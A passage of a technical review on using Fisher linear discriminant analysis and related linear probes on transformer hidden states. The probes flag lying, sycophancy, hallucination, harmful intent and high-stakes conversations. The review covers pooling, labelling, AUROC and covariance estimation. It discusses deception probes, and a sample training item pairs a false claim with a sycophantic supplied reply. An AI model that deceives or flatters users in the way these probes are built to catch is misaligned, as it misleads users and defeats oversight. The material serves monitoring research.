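# Fisher linear discriminant analysis on transformer hidden states: methods, assumptions and pitfalls for classifying model behaviour

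## Hidden states, behaviour labels and probes

Fisher linear discriminant analysis is a statistical method for telling two groups apart. It takes the same set of measurements for every member of both groups and assigns each measurement a weight, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for one group and low for the other. Researchers who study large language models apply it, and a few closely related methods, to the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. The groups are then defined by the model's behaviour, such as answers in which it lied and answers in which it didn't, or requests it refused and requests it carried out.

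Researchers call a small classifier of this kind a probe if they leave the model's own weights unchanged. The word comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. At each layer of an image-recognition network, they fitted a linear classifier to predict the image's class from the layer's output, and recorded the error. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points, which take readings without influencing the network. In ResNet-50, the error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block. They also warned that a probe with too many input features can overfit, which makes its readings meaningless. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026), Azaria and Mitchell applied the technique to language models in 2023,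 fitting classifiers that predict from internal activations whether a statement is true.

There are two arguments for probing a model's hidden states rather than reading what it writes. Bajwa and Poesio argue that the output can't be taken at face value, because even the step-by-step reasoning that some models write out does not always match the computation behind the answer. The second argument is that probes need far less computation than a separate monitor. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) use probes to flag conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. Because the model already computes its activations when it replies, their preferred probe adds only about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 24 billion for a monitor that runs the mid-sized model Gemma-3-12B. The argument from computation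 is the firmer of the two. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states show up only in the activations and never in the text.

### From a prompt to hidden states

A transformer, the architecture of the language models in question, first cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector; each computes an update and adds it on. For a single token, and leaving aside some rescaling of the inputs, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the step from one layer to the next in a form equivalent to

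$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)},$$

where $a^{(\ell)}$ is the output of the attention part at layer $\ell$ and $m^{(\ell)}$ is the output of the feed-forward part, which takes $h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)}$ as its input. Unrolled back to the start, $h^{(\ell)}$ is just the embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream. The vector it holds for one token after a given layer is the hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into probabilities for the token that comes next.

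Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that many of these experiments use, has 32 layers, and each hidden state is a vector of 4,096 numbers. A 50-token prompt therefore produces 1,600 hidden states, or about 6.5 million numbers.

Each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. A token's hidden state therefore cannot depend on later tokens, and only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole text.

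There is no general reason to expect a single coordinate of a hidden state to represent anything in particular. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and rotate the matrices that interact with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for *directions*, which are weighted combinations of all the coordinates. The scale of the coordinates also differs between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports that the average variance of a coordinate among texts that share a label was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model.

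### One vector per example

Fisher's method needs one vector for each labelled example, but a transformer produces one per token at each layer. The analyst therefore has to choose a layer and which tokens to use, then combine those tokens' hidden states into a single vector, a step called pooling.

The simplest choice is to keep the hidden state of the last token and drop the rest. Mean pooling averages over tokens instead. Maximum pooling comes in two versions that are easy to confuse. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) it takes the largest value of each coordinate over all tokens, so that the pooled vector may combine coordinates from many different tokens. McKenzie and colleagues compute a score for each token first and then keep the highest score. For the mean, this difference in order vanishes. With a linear probe $w$ and $n$ tokens,

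$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w^\top h_i \;=\; w^\top\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\right),$$

so the average of the scores is the score of the average. The left-hand side is how *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines the linear probe that serves there as a baseline. More elaborate schemes exist too. An attention probe learns from the labelled data how much weight to give each token, and *PoolBench* (2026) includes rules such as averaging only over the tokens inside named entities.

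Results conflict on which rule works best, probably because the relevant information sits in different places in the text. McKenzie and colleagues found that last-token probes consistently did badly, while Sadeghi and Becker got better separation from the last token than from maximum pooling, for both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models they tried. EleutherAI, a research group, compared last-token with mean pooling on two collections of datasets; the mean generally did better on one and the last token on the other. Whether a conversation is high-stakes can depend on nearly every word in it, and an average retains some information from each. If only one or two tokens carry the signal, an average dilutes it. The maximum would keep it but is more sensitive to outliers.

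Which tokens are pooled can matter as much as how they are pooled. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) leaves out the prompt and pools over the 128 tokens the model generates. Bajwa and Poesio removed the chat template's formatting tokens from their high-stakes data. These tokens were identical in both classes, made up 53% of the tokens in a training example, and diluted the pooled signal.

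Probing also requires choosing a layer. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation, which means fitting on part of the training data, checking on the remainder, and rotating the parts. Accuracy rose up to about layer 30 and then slowly declined. Alain and Bengio's image networks showed no such decline, probably because training pushes the last layer of an image classifier to make exactly the probed classes easy to separate, whereas the last layer of a language model is trained to help predict the next token. Sadeghi and Becker instead fixed the layer beforehand, at about 0.44 of the model's depth. When they later tried ten depths, they compared the layers on the measure of separation defined below, averaged over the concepts they studied. Their original choice was within 0.004 of the best layer in every model.

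Both procedures choose the layer without using the test results, which is why layer and token should be treated as part of the method rather than as technical settings. With 32 layers and three pooling rules, there are 96 candidate classifiers. If a researcher tries them all on the test examples and reports the best result, that result is partly due to luck.

### Where the labels come from

A behaviour label records, usually as yes or no, how the model behaved in one example. It can be based on the behaviour requested in the prompt or on what the model actually did, and the two are not interchangeable.

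Bajwa and Poesio took their training labels for deception from the prompt, using a design borrowed from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They built a pair of conversations around each of 306 true facts. The opening instruction tells the model that it is an honest assistant in one conversation and a deceptive one in the other. The rest is identical. A user asks for a fact, and the assistant's turn contains the fact without its last five words, so that it could still end truthfully or falsely. The probe gets only the truncated fact, which is 7 of the 56 tokens in their illustration. They excluded the opening instruction because it contains the label as a word, which would make the task trivial.

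The model has not lied in any of these examples, because it hasn't written anything. The label records an instruction, and the hidden states differ because that instruction appears earlier in the text. Apollo's researchers interpret the difference as something like the model's "intent" to finish the sentence deceptively, which may be right, but it is an interpretation. If the model then continues the text and gives a false answer because the prompt told it to lie, that is instructed deception. Even then, the prompt is an imperfect guide to the behaviour, since a model may tell the truth when told to lie or say something false without being told to.

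The other kind of label requires running the model and judging its answers. Sadeghi and Becker did this with 4,000 factual questions from PopQA. For each question, the model gave one answer by always choosing the most probable next token and five more by random sampling. They judged each answer as correct, wrong or an abstention, and labelled the question by whether any of the six was correct. The probe predicted this label from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had produced any answer. Such labels are specific to one model and one way of sampling from it. Sadeghi and Becker caution that their labels record whether a correct answer was reachable under the decoding they tested, not whether the model knows the fact.

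Some datasets have labels that describe the text rather than the model's behaviour. For example, McKenzie and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, grade each conversation as high- or low-stakes. This label would be the same whichever model processed the conversation.

Researchers can compute a transformer's hidden states for any text, including an "assistant" reply that the model never produced. In the training set that Bajwa and Poesio use for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), a geography professor claims that Bishkek is in Germany, and the supplied reply either agrees or gives the correct country, Kyrgyzstan. Supplied replies let the researcher include both versions of every exchange, in equal numbers, and study behaviour that the model rarely or never shows on its own. But a label on a supplied reply doesn't show that the model would have written it, or that the hidden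 states would look the same when the model is sycophantic in its own replies. To support a claim about the model's own sycophancy, researchers need replies that the model generated.

### Scores, thresholds and the AUROC

Once every example has a vector $h$ and a label, we find a direction $w$ and compute the score $s = w^\top h$, the weighted sum from the beginning of this section. Fisher's method, the plain difference between the two class means, and logistic regression obtain $w$ in different ways but use it to compute the score in the same way. The classifier also needs a threshold, and it flags the examples that score above it.

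Researchers fit $w$ on a training set of labelled examples and measure its performance on a held-out test set. Because $w$ has thousands of weights, it can separate the training examples even when their labels are random, so only the test result is informative. Many studies keep a third set for making choices such as which layer to use.

Performance depends on the threshold. A low one catches more of the positives (the lies, for instance) and also lets through more false alarms. The share of positives above the threshold is the true positive rate, TPR, and the share of negatives above it is the false positive rate, FPR. Suppose a test set has three positives, with scores 4.1, 2.6 and 0.3, and three negatives, with scores 1.2, −0.5 and −2.0. Lowering the threshold step by step gives:

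| Threshold | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| −1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| −3 | 1 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR, and the AUROC is the area under it. Here the curve has height 2/3 over the first third of the horizontal axis and height 1 over the rest, so the area is 2/9 + 6/9 = 8/9, or about 0.89.

A quicker way to compute the AUROC is to count pairs, because it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. The example has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs. The positives at 4.1 and 2.6 each score higher than all three negatives, and the positive at 0.3 scores higher than all but the negative at 1.2, so the AUROC is 8/9. (A tie would count as half.) A classifier that ignores its input gets 0.5 on average, a perfect one gets 1, and a value well below 0.5 suggests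 that the direction points the wrong way. With so few examples, reversing the order of one pair changes the AUROC by 0.11, so an AUROC from a small test set is uncertain.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing 4.1 to 400 would leave it the same. This is convenient when methods score on different scales. Bajwa and Poesio prefer it to accuracy for this reason, since accuracy requires a fixed threshold, and the same threshold means different things for a mean-difference score and a logistic-regression score.

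Anyone who deploys a probe has to choose a threshold, but AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on datasets unlike their training data. With a threshold that falsely flagged only 1% of the harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones.

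## How Fisher's method finds a direction

Ronald Fisher developed his method on irises. He had four measurements (the length and width of the sepals and petals) for 50 flowers from each of three species. In *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems* (Fisher, 1936), he looked for the weighted sum of these measurements that would put the means of two species as far apart as possible, relative to the standard deviation within a species. For hidden states, we look for the same kind of weighted sum, but over thousands of coordinates instead of four.

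### The criterion and its solution

Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the mean hidden states of the positive and negative classes, and let $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ be their difference. Let $\Sigma$ be the within-class covariance. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate among examples with the same label, and its other entries hold the covariances between pairs of coordinates. If the two classes have different covariances $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$, Sadeghi and Becker use the weighted average $\Sigma = (1-\pi)\Sigma_0 + \pi\Sigma_1$, where $\pi$ is the share of positive examples.

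With weights $w$, the mean scores of the two classes differ by $w\cdot\delta$, and the variance of the scores within a class is $w^\top\Sigma w$. Fisher's ratio, squared, is therefore

$$J(w) = \frac{(w\cdot\delta)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}.$$

Doubling every weight multiplies the top and the bottom by four and leaves $J$ unchanged, so only the direction of $w$ matters. At a maximum the gradient of $J$ is zero. Differentiating the fraction and cancelling the common factor $2(w\cdot\delta)$ gives

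$$(w^\top\Sigma w)\,\delta = (w\cdot\delta)\,\Sigma w.$$

Both brackets are ordinary numbers, so the equation requires $\Sigma w$ to point along $\delta$. Multiplying by the inverse of $\Sigma$ gives the Fisher direction,

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe the same formula as a change of coordinates, which makes it easier to see why it maximizes $J$. Multiplying every hidden state by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ gives coordinates that are uncorrelated and have variance 1 within each class. The spread is then the same in every direction, so the best direction runs from one class mean to the other. In the original coordinates, that direction corresponds to the weights $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. The value of $J$ there is $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, the squared distance between the means in the new coordinates.

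### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a hidden state has only two coordinates. The class means differ by 1 in each, so $\delta = (1, 1)$. Within each class, the first coordinate has variance 4, the second has variance 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. Dividing each component of $\delta$ by the variance of that coordinate gives the Fisher direction, $(0.25, 4)$.

To compare directions we need the gap between the class means measured in within-class standard deviations. This number is called $d'$ ("d-prime"), and it equals $\sqrt{J}$. If the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same variance, then

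$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the AUROC compares pairs of examples, and the difference between two independent scores has twice the variance of one score.

| Direction $w$ | Gap between means | Standard deviation | $d'$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate only, (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
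| Second coordinate only, (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Mean difference, (1, 1) | 2 | 2.06 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Fisher direction, (0.25, 4) | 4.25 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 0.93 |

The mean difference does worse than the second coordinate alone because it adds the noisy first coordinate at full weight. Fisher's method gives the first coordinate one-sixteenth of the weight of the second, which is slightly better than dropping it.

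When coordinates are correlated, the Fisher direction can give a large weight to a coordinate that carries no information about the label by itself. Suppose $\delta = (1, 0)$, so that the mean of the second coordinate is the same in both classes, and let both variances be 1 with a correlation of 0.8. The Fisher direction is then proportional to $(1, -0.8)$. The second coordinate contains much of the same noise as the first, so subtracting it cancels part of that noise and raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88. The Fisher weights are therefore a poor guide to which coordinates differ between the classes. Sadeghi and Becker show that multiplying the Fisher direction by the covariance of all the hidden states, both classes together, recovers a multiple of $\delta$, which does show where the classes differ.

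Some analysts use only the variances. To detect malicious instructions, *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) fits what it calls Fisher's linear discriminant to scores computed from a model's attention rather than to hidden states. It sets every covariance between coordinates to zero to reduce the number of parameters and the risk of overfitting. In the correlated example, this version would give the plain mean difference, with its AUROC of 0.76.

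### What the method assumes

Deriving a direction from Fisher's ratio requires only that the means and covariances exist and that $\Sigma$ has an inverse. The classes don't have to be normally distributed or have equal covariances. According to *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI* (Mardia, 2023), Fisher set up the problem without assuming any distribution, and assumed approximate normality only to calculate the misclassification rate. *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements* (Fisher, 1938) describes the resulting function as better at discriminating than any other linear function. That is true if "better" means a larger $J$, but another classifier could still have a higher AUROC.

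The stronger claim requires both classes to be Gaussian, meaning that their hidden states follow multivariate normal distributions, and to share one covariance $\Sigma$. The best possible score is then the logarithm of how much more probable a hidden state is under one class than under the other. Each log-density contains a term that is quadratic in $h$. With a shared covariance these terms are identical and cancel, which leaves

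$$\log\frac{p_1(h)}{p_0(h)} = w\cdot\left(h - \frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2}\right), \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

The Fisher score therefore ranks examples in the same order as the likelihood ratio, and Sadeghi and Becker note that no other score, linear or nonlinear, can have a higher AUROC.

The same formula gives the threshold. If both classes are equally common, an example is more likely to be positive than negative when its score exceeds the score of the midpoint between the class means. Otherwise the class frequencies add a constant, and the rule with the fewest expected errors flags an example when

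$$w\cdot h > w\cdot\frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2} + \log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

Here $w$ must be exactly $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, not a rescaled version, because the constant is in the units of the score. The value of $\pi$ is the share of positives in the setting where the classifier will run. Researchers often fit on equal numbers of lies and honest answers, but lies may be rare in real use. Suppose that 1% of answers are lies in the uncorrelated example above. The constant is then $\log 99 \approx 4.6$, which is more than the gap of 4.25 between the class means. With this threshold, the classifier catches only about 12% of the lies and has a false positive rate of about 0.06%. It still makes the fewest total errors, because lies are so rare that missing most of them adds few errors. A lower threshold is better if missing a lie is worse than raising a false alarm.

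Changing the frequencies in this way moves the threshold but not the direction, so the AUROC stays the same. However, if $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ differ, the share of positives in the fitting data can change the direction, because it affects how much weight each matrix gets in the average $\Sigma$.

Mardia tested Fisher's iris data for skewness and kurtosis (how heavy the tails are) and found no significant departure from normality in any species. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested whether language models' hidden states are normally distributed. They recorded last-token hidden states for supplied factual and hallucinated answers in three models and three datasets, and rejected normality for both classes in all nine model-dataset combinations.

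Sample size explains part of the contrast. A test on 50 flowers can detect only large departures from normality, while the smallest of the three hallucination datasets has 4,135 examples, enough to detect slight ones. Lee and colleagues report moderate skewness, at most 0.55 in absolute value, but their lowest excess kurtosis is −1.1, close to the −1.2 of a uniform distribution. A class that contains two separate clusters can produce such a value.

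### When the classes differ in shape

If two Gaussian classes have different covariances, the quadratic terms no longer cancel and the best boundary is curved. A quadratic classifier can follow it, but needs a separate covariance for each class, which for hidden states of 4,096 numbers means about 8.4 million distinct entries apiece. Most researchers therefore keep a linear score. The AUROC of a linear score on two Gaussian classes is

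$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\delta}{\sqrt{w^\top(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)w}}\right),$$

and the argument that maximised $J$ also maximises this expression, at $w \propto (\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)^{-1}\delta$. Liu, Liu and Halabi (2011), writing about how to combine medical biomarkers, credit this problem's solution to Su and Liu (1993), in *Linear-Combinations of Multiple Diagnostic Markers*. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, $\Sigma$ is half of $\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1$, so the Fisher direction still has the highest AUROC of any linear score. With 900 honest answers and 100 lies, the weighted average mostly reflects the honest answers, and the two directions can differ.

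The direction with the highest AUROC may not catch the most positives at a low false positive rate. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold has to be 2.33 of the negatives' standard deviations above their mean, so a direction along which the negatives vary little has an advantage that AUROC only partly reflects. Su and Liu found that if one class's covariance matrix is a multiple of the other's, the Fisher direction catches at least as many positives as any other linear score at every false positive rate, so no other linear score has a higher AUROC.

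Labels such as "deceptive" often cover several behaviours, which can hurt classification more than unequal covariances do. Suppose half of the lies shift the hidden state by $(2, 0)$ relative to honest answers and half shift it by $(0, 2)$, with variance 1 in every direction around each centre. A separate classifier for either kind of lie would have an AUROC of 0.92. For all lies together, $\delta$ and the Fisher direction are both $(1, 1)$, and the AUROC falls to 0.84. If the two shifts are opposite and equally common, they cancel and $\delta$ is zero.

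Marks and Tegmark saw shifts of both kinds. They plotted hidden states for statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and for the same statements with "smaller". True and false statements separated in opposite directions for the two wordings in LLaMA-2 13B, but in the same direction in LLaMA-2 70B. For statements about cities and their negations, the two directions were roughly perpendicular in a middle layer of the 13B model.

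Cancellation can also be useful. In Marks and Tegmark's plain statements about cities, truth correlated with the probability the model assigned to the text (0.85), because true statements such as "Paris is in France" also tend to be likely. In the negated statements, the correlation was −0.63. Fitting on both sets partly cancels the two correlations, so $\delta$ depends less on how probable the text is and more on whether it is true.

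In the extreme case, the two classes have the same mean and differ only in spread. For example, honest answers might have variance 1 along some coordinate and invented answers variance 9 around the same mean. Distance from the mean would then separate them with an AUROC of 0.80, but a linear score on that coordinate would get exactly 0.5. Fisher's formula gives $\Sigma^{-1}\delta = 0$, which does not define a direction. Other linear methods do no better. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues that when the class means are equal, the best linear predictor under any convex loss, including squared error and logistic loss, is a constant. Software will still return a direction, because the means of two finite samples are never exactly equal, but that direction is fitted to noise.

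Removing the component along $\delta$ from every hidden state makes the class means equal, so by this theorem a linear classifier then has to fail on any dataset, apart from estimation error. Lee and colleagues removed this component and found that the AUROC of logistic regression fell from 0.928 to 0.499. They took this as evidence that the mean shift is necessary for detecting hallucinations, but the drop would occur even if the classes also differed in another way, such as in spread.

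Variation in the length of hidden states that is unrelated to the label can also make linear scores worse at separating the classes. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compares ways to separate harmful from harmless requests. In three versions of a Qwen2.5 model, the mean difference and a direction optimised for AUROC both fell below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20, while a score based on the angle between the hidden state and a fitted direction stayed above 0.95. Variation in length is a likely cause of this gap, because the angle does not depend on the length of the vector. However, the comparison does not include a covariance-corrected direction, which might also have dealt with this variation.

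### How the other linear classifiers compare

The mean-difference direction is the Fisher direction with $\Sigma$ replaced by the identity matrix. The two agree if the within-class spread is the same in all directions, or if $\delta$ lies along a principal axis of $\Sigma$, since $\Sigma^{-1}$ then only rescales $\delta$. Among all directions of unit length, the mean difference gives the widest gap between the class means, regardless of the within-class spread.

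Fitting a linear function by least squares to labels of 1 for positives and 0 for negatives gives the same direction as Fisher's method, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Least squares uses the covariance of all the examples together, $\Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\delta^\top$, instead of the covariance within classes, $\Sigma$, but the extra term only changes the length of the solution. This holds for any distribution, even in a finite sample, provided that $\Sigma$ is invertible. Mardia notes that Fisher made this connection to regression in 1936.

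Logistic regression models the log-odds of the positive label as a linear function of $h$ and chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable. A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples), while penalizing examples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side. Neither method estimates a covariance, but Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the Fisher direction when the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance and data is unlimited. Their proof changes coordinates so that the covariance is the identity. Both classes are then spherical and symmetric about the line through their centres, so tilting the weights away from this line cannot lower the loss. The same symmetry argument covers the support vector machine if the classes are balanced and the penalty on the size of the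 weights is negligible.

If the classes are not Gaussian, the methods can find different directions even with unlimited data. Every example contributes to the means and covariances that Fisher's method and least squares use, so a few extreme hidden states can shift the direction. Logistic regression gives little weight to examples it already classifies correctly by a wide margin.

The two methods also give different directions when a linear boundary can separate the training examples perfectly, as it usually can with a few hundred examples and thousands of dimensions. Once logistic regression has found weights that classify every example correctly, doubling them raises the probability it assigns to every correct label, so no finite weights are best. Analysts prevent the weights from growing without limit by penalising large ones, but the strength of the penalty then affects the direction.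 Sadeghi and Becker note that as the penalty approaches zero, logistic regression tends towards the maximum-margin direction, which a support vector machine computes for separable data. This direction depends only on the examples nearest the boundary, so one mislabelled example among them can change it considerably.

As the penalty grows, the weights shrink towards zero and the fitted direction approaches the mean difference. "Logistic regression" on hidden states can therefore mean anything from a maximum-margin classifier to nearly a mean difference, so a paper that doesn't report its penalty only partly specifies its method. Similarly, Fisher's method requires shrinkage when there are fewer examples than dimensions, because $\Sigma$ then has no inverse. With strong shrinkage towards the identity matrix, Fisher's direction also approaches the mean difference.

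### Marks and Tegmark's probes for truth

Marks and Tegmark used both the plain and the covariance-corrected direction to look for a representation of truth in language models. They built sets of simple statements on topics such as the locations of cities ("The city of Denver is in Vietnam"), translations of Spanish words and comparisons of numbers. For each statement, they recorded a hidden state of LLaMA-2 at the closing punctuation mark, using layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

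They started from a weakness of logistic regression. Suppose the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated property along another, and the two are not at right angles. Logistic regression will tilt its direction to reduce interference from the property, even if the property varies independently of truth. For example, let truth add $\pm(1, 0)$ to the hidden state and let the property add $f(0.6, 0.8)$, where $f$ varies. The mean difference points along the truth direction, $(1, 0)$, but its score includes $0.6f$ as noise. The direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ is at right angles to the property's direction, so its score doesn't include $f$, but it lies 37 degrees away from the truth direction. If any remaining noise is small and equal in all directions, Fisher's method gives almost exactly $(0.8, -0.6)$.

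The mean difference is therefore the better choice here for studying how the model represents truth, while the Fisher direction is better for classifying statements of this kind. Marks and Tegmark defined a probe for each purpose and called both mass-mean probes. The first scores a hidden state with $\delta$ and the second with $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which they identify as linear discriminant analysis. They used the second only when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements. For other datasets they used the first, because a covariance measured on sentences about cities may not describe how sentences about numbers vary.

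In the two larger models, the mass-mean probes were about as accurate across datasets as logistic regression, but in the 7-billion-parameter model they did worse. Marks and Tegmark argued for the mean difference mainly because they found it more effective for steering.

Some independent evidence supports the caution about covariances measured on other data. *How well do truth probes generalise?* compares eight ways of fitting a truth probe to Llama-2-13b-chat. Linear discriminant analysis did better than the mean difference on the dataset used for fitting and worse on other datasets. The post doesn't explain why, but a covariance correction fitted to the quirks of one dataset would have this effect.

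### Checking what a paper calls "LDA" or "Fisher"

Researchers do not use these names consistently. Llorente-Saguer writes $w_{\text{LDA}}$ for the normalised mean difference, explaining that it equals Fisher's direction if both classes have the same covariance and equal spread in every direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the same symbol for the direction computed with the inverse of the within-class covariance. Llorente-Saguer reports an average AUROC of 0.975 for $w_{\text{LDA}}$ across 12 models, but this result is for the mean difference and does not show whether correcting for covariance would help.

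The results of Lee and colleagues are even easier to misread. Their text correctly defines Fisher's direction as $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, but the column headed "Fisher" in their comparison with logistic regression contains scores for the raw mean difference, which they chose as a lower bound that needs no matrix inversion. That column averages 0.834 against 0.952 for logistic regression, so a reader relying on the heading would conclude that Fisher's method trails by 0.118. When they added the step that distinguishes Fisher's method from the mean difference, inverting a covariance matrix (with shrinkage), the average rose to 0.920 and the gap shrank by nearly three-quarters, to 0.032.

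| Work | Name used | Direction computed | Covariance inverted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | mass-mean probe | $\delta$ | no |
| Marks and Tegmark | mass-mean probe, version for data like the training set | $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ | yes |
| Llorente-Saguer | $w_{\text{LDA}}$ | $\delta$, scaled to length 1 | no |
| *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* | $w_{\text{LDA}}$ | $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ | yes |
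| Lee and colleagues | "Fisher" column | $\delta$ | no |
| Lee and colleagues | shrinkage LDA | $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ with a shrunken $\Sigma$ | yes |
| *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* | Fisher's linear discriminant | $\delta$ divided by the summed class variances | variances only |

If a paper prints its formula, readers can see whether it used Fisher's method or the mean difference. If it doesn't, the number of examples is a good clue. A covariance estimated from 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions has no inverse, so using Fisher's method would have required shrinkage, a pseudo-inverse or fewer dimensions. A paper that mentions none of these probably used the mean difference. It also matters whether the researchers first divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, because a mean difference computed on the rescaled coordinates is nearly the same classifier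 as the variances-only version of Fisher's method, even though the code never inverts a matrix.

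## Estimating the covariance with fewer examples than dimensions

Fisher estimated ten distinct covariance entries from 50 flowers per species. With 200 labelled hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, the estimated covariance has no inverse, so his formula doesn't work as written. Several methods avoid this problem, but they can produce very different directions from the same data.

### Why the estimate has no inverse

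Let $x_i$ be the deviation of training example $i$ from the training mean of its own class. With two classes, the usual estimate of the within-class covariance is

$$S = \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top.$$

The estimated variance along a unit direction $v$ is the sum of the squares $(v\cdot x_i)^2$ divided by $n-2$, so it is zero if $v$ is perpendicular to every deviation $x_i$. Two hundred examples give 200 deviations, but these span at most 198 dimensions, because the deviations within each class add up to zero and the last one therefore follows from the others. In the other 3,898 dimensions the estimated variance is exactly zero, and inverting $S$ would mean dividing by zero. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (Qu, 2026) gives the general bound that the rank of the estimate is at most the number of examples minus the number of classes.

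The estimate is also poor inside those 198 dimensions. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction. The 4,096 eigenvalues of $S$ still average about 1, but 3,898 of them are zero, so the rest average about 21. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of covariance matrices estimated from random data, these nonzero eigenvalues range from about 13 to 31.

Having more examples than dimensions makes $S$ invertible but not necessarily accurate. In six of the nine model-dataset combinations that Lee and colleagues tested, the training examples outnumber the dimensions. But one dataset has only about 4,680 training examples, and two of the models have 4,096 dimensions. In those cases, if all true variances were 1, the estimates would range from about 0.004 to 3.7. The inverse would then weight some directions about 900 times as heavily as others, although all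 should be weighted equally.

### What happens as the ridge goes to zero

The simplest repair is to add a small constant $\lambda$, called a ridge, to every diagonal entry. The matrix $S+\lambda I$ always has an inverse. It is tempting to make $\lambda$ tiny, so as to change $S$ as little as possible, but Sadeghi and Becker show that this doesn't approach the Fisher direction. Let $v_k$ be the eigenvectors of $S$ with positive eigenvalues $e_k$, let $P$ be the projection onto their span, and let $\hat\delta$ be the estimated mean difference. Then

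$$\lambda (S+\lambda I)^{-1}\hat\delta = \sum_k \frac{\lambda}{e_k+\lambda}\,(v_k\cdot\hat\delta)\,v_k + (I-P)\hat\delta.$$

As $\lambda$ goes to zero, every term in the sum vanishes, leaving only $(I-P)\hat\delta$, the part of the mean difference that lies outside the span of the within-class deviations. This direction is orthogonal to every deviation, so all training examples of a class receive the same score. The two classes receive different scores, so the training AUROC is 1.

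For example, take four examples in three dimensions. The positives are $(2,1,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, and the negatives are $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,-1,0)$. The difference between the class means is $(1,1,1)$, and the deviations from those means lie along the first two coordinates. As the ridge shrinks to zero, the discriminant direction therefore approaches $(0,0,1)$, which scores both positives 1 and both negatives 0. The third coordinate gets all the weight because it didn't vary within either class, but with two examples per class that could easily be chance.

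The resulting classifier isn't always bad. If the spread is about equal in all directions, removing 198 of 4,096 dimensions hardly changes the mean difference, and if those 198 contain most of the noise, removing them may help. The classifier is worst when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions. With 4,000 examples, only 98 dimensions remain outside the span, and the part of $\hat\delta$ that remains may be mostly estimation error. Adding labelled data can therefore make a classifier with almost no ridge worse.

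Another common repair is the truncated pseudo-inverse, which inverts the positive eigenvalues and ignores the rest:

$$S^{+}\hat\delta = \sum_k \frac{1}{e_k}\,(v_k\cdot\hat\delta)\,v_k.$$

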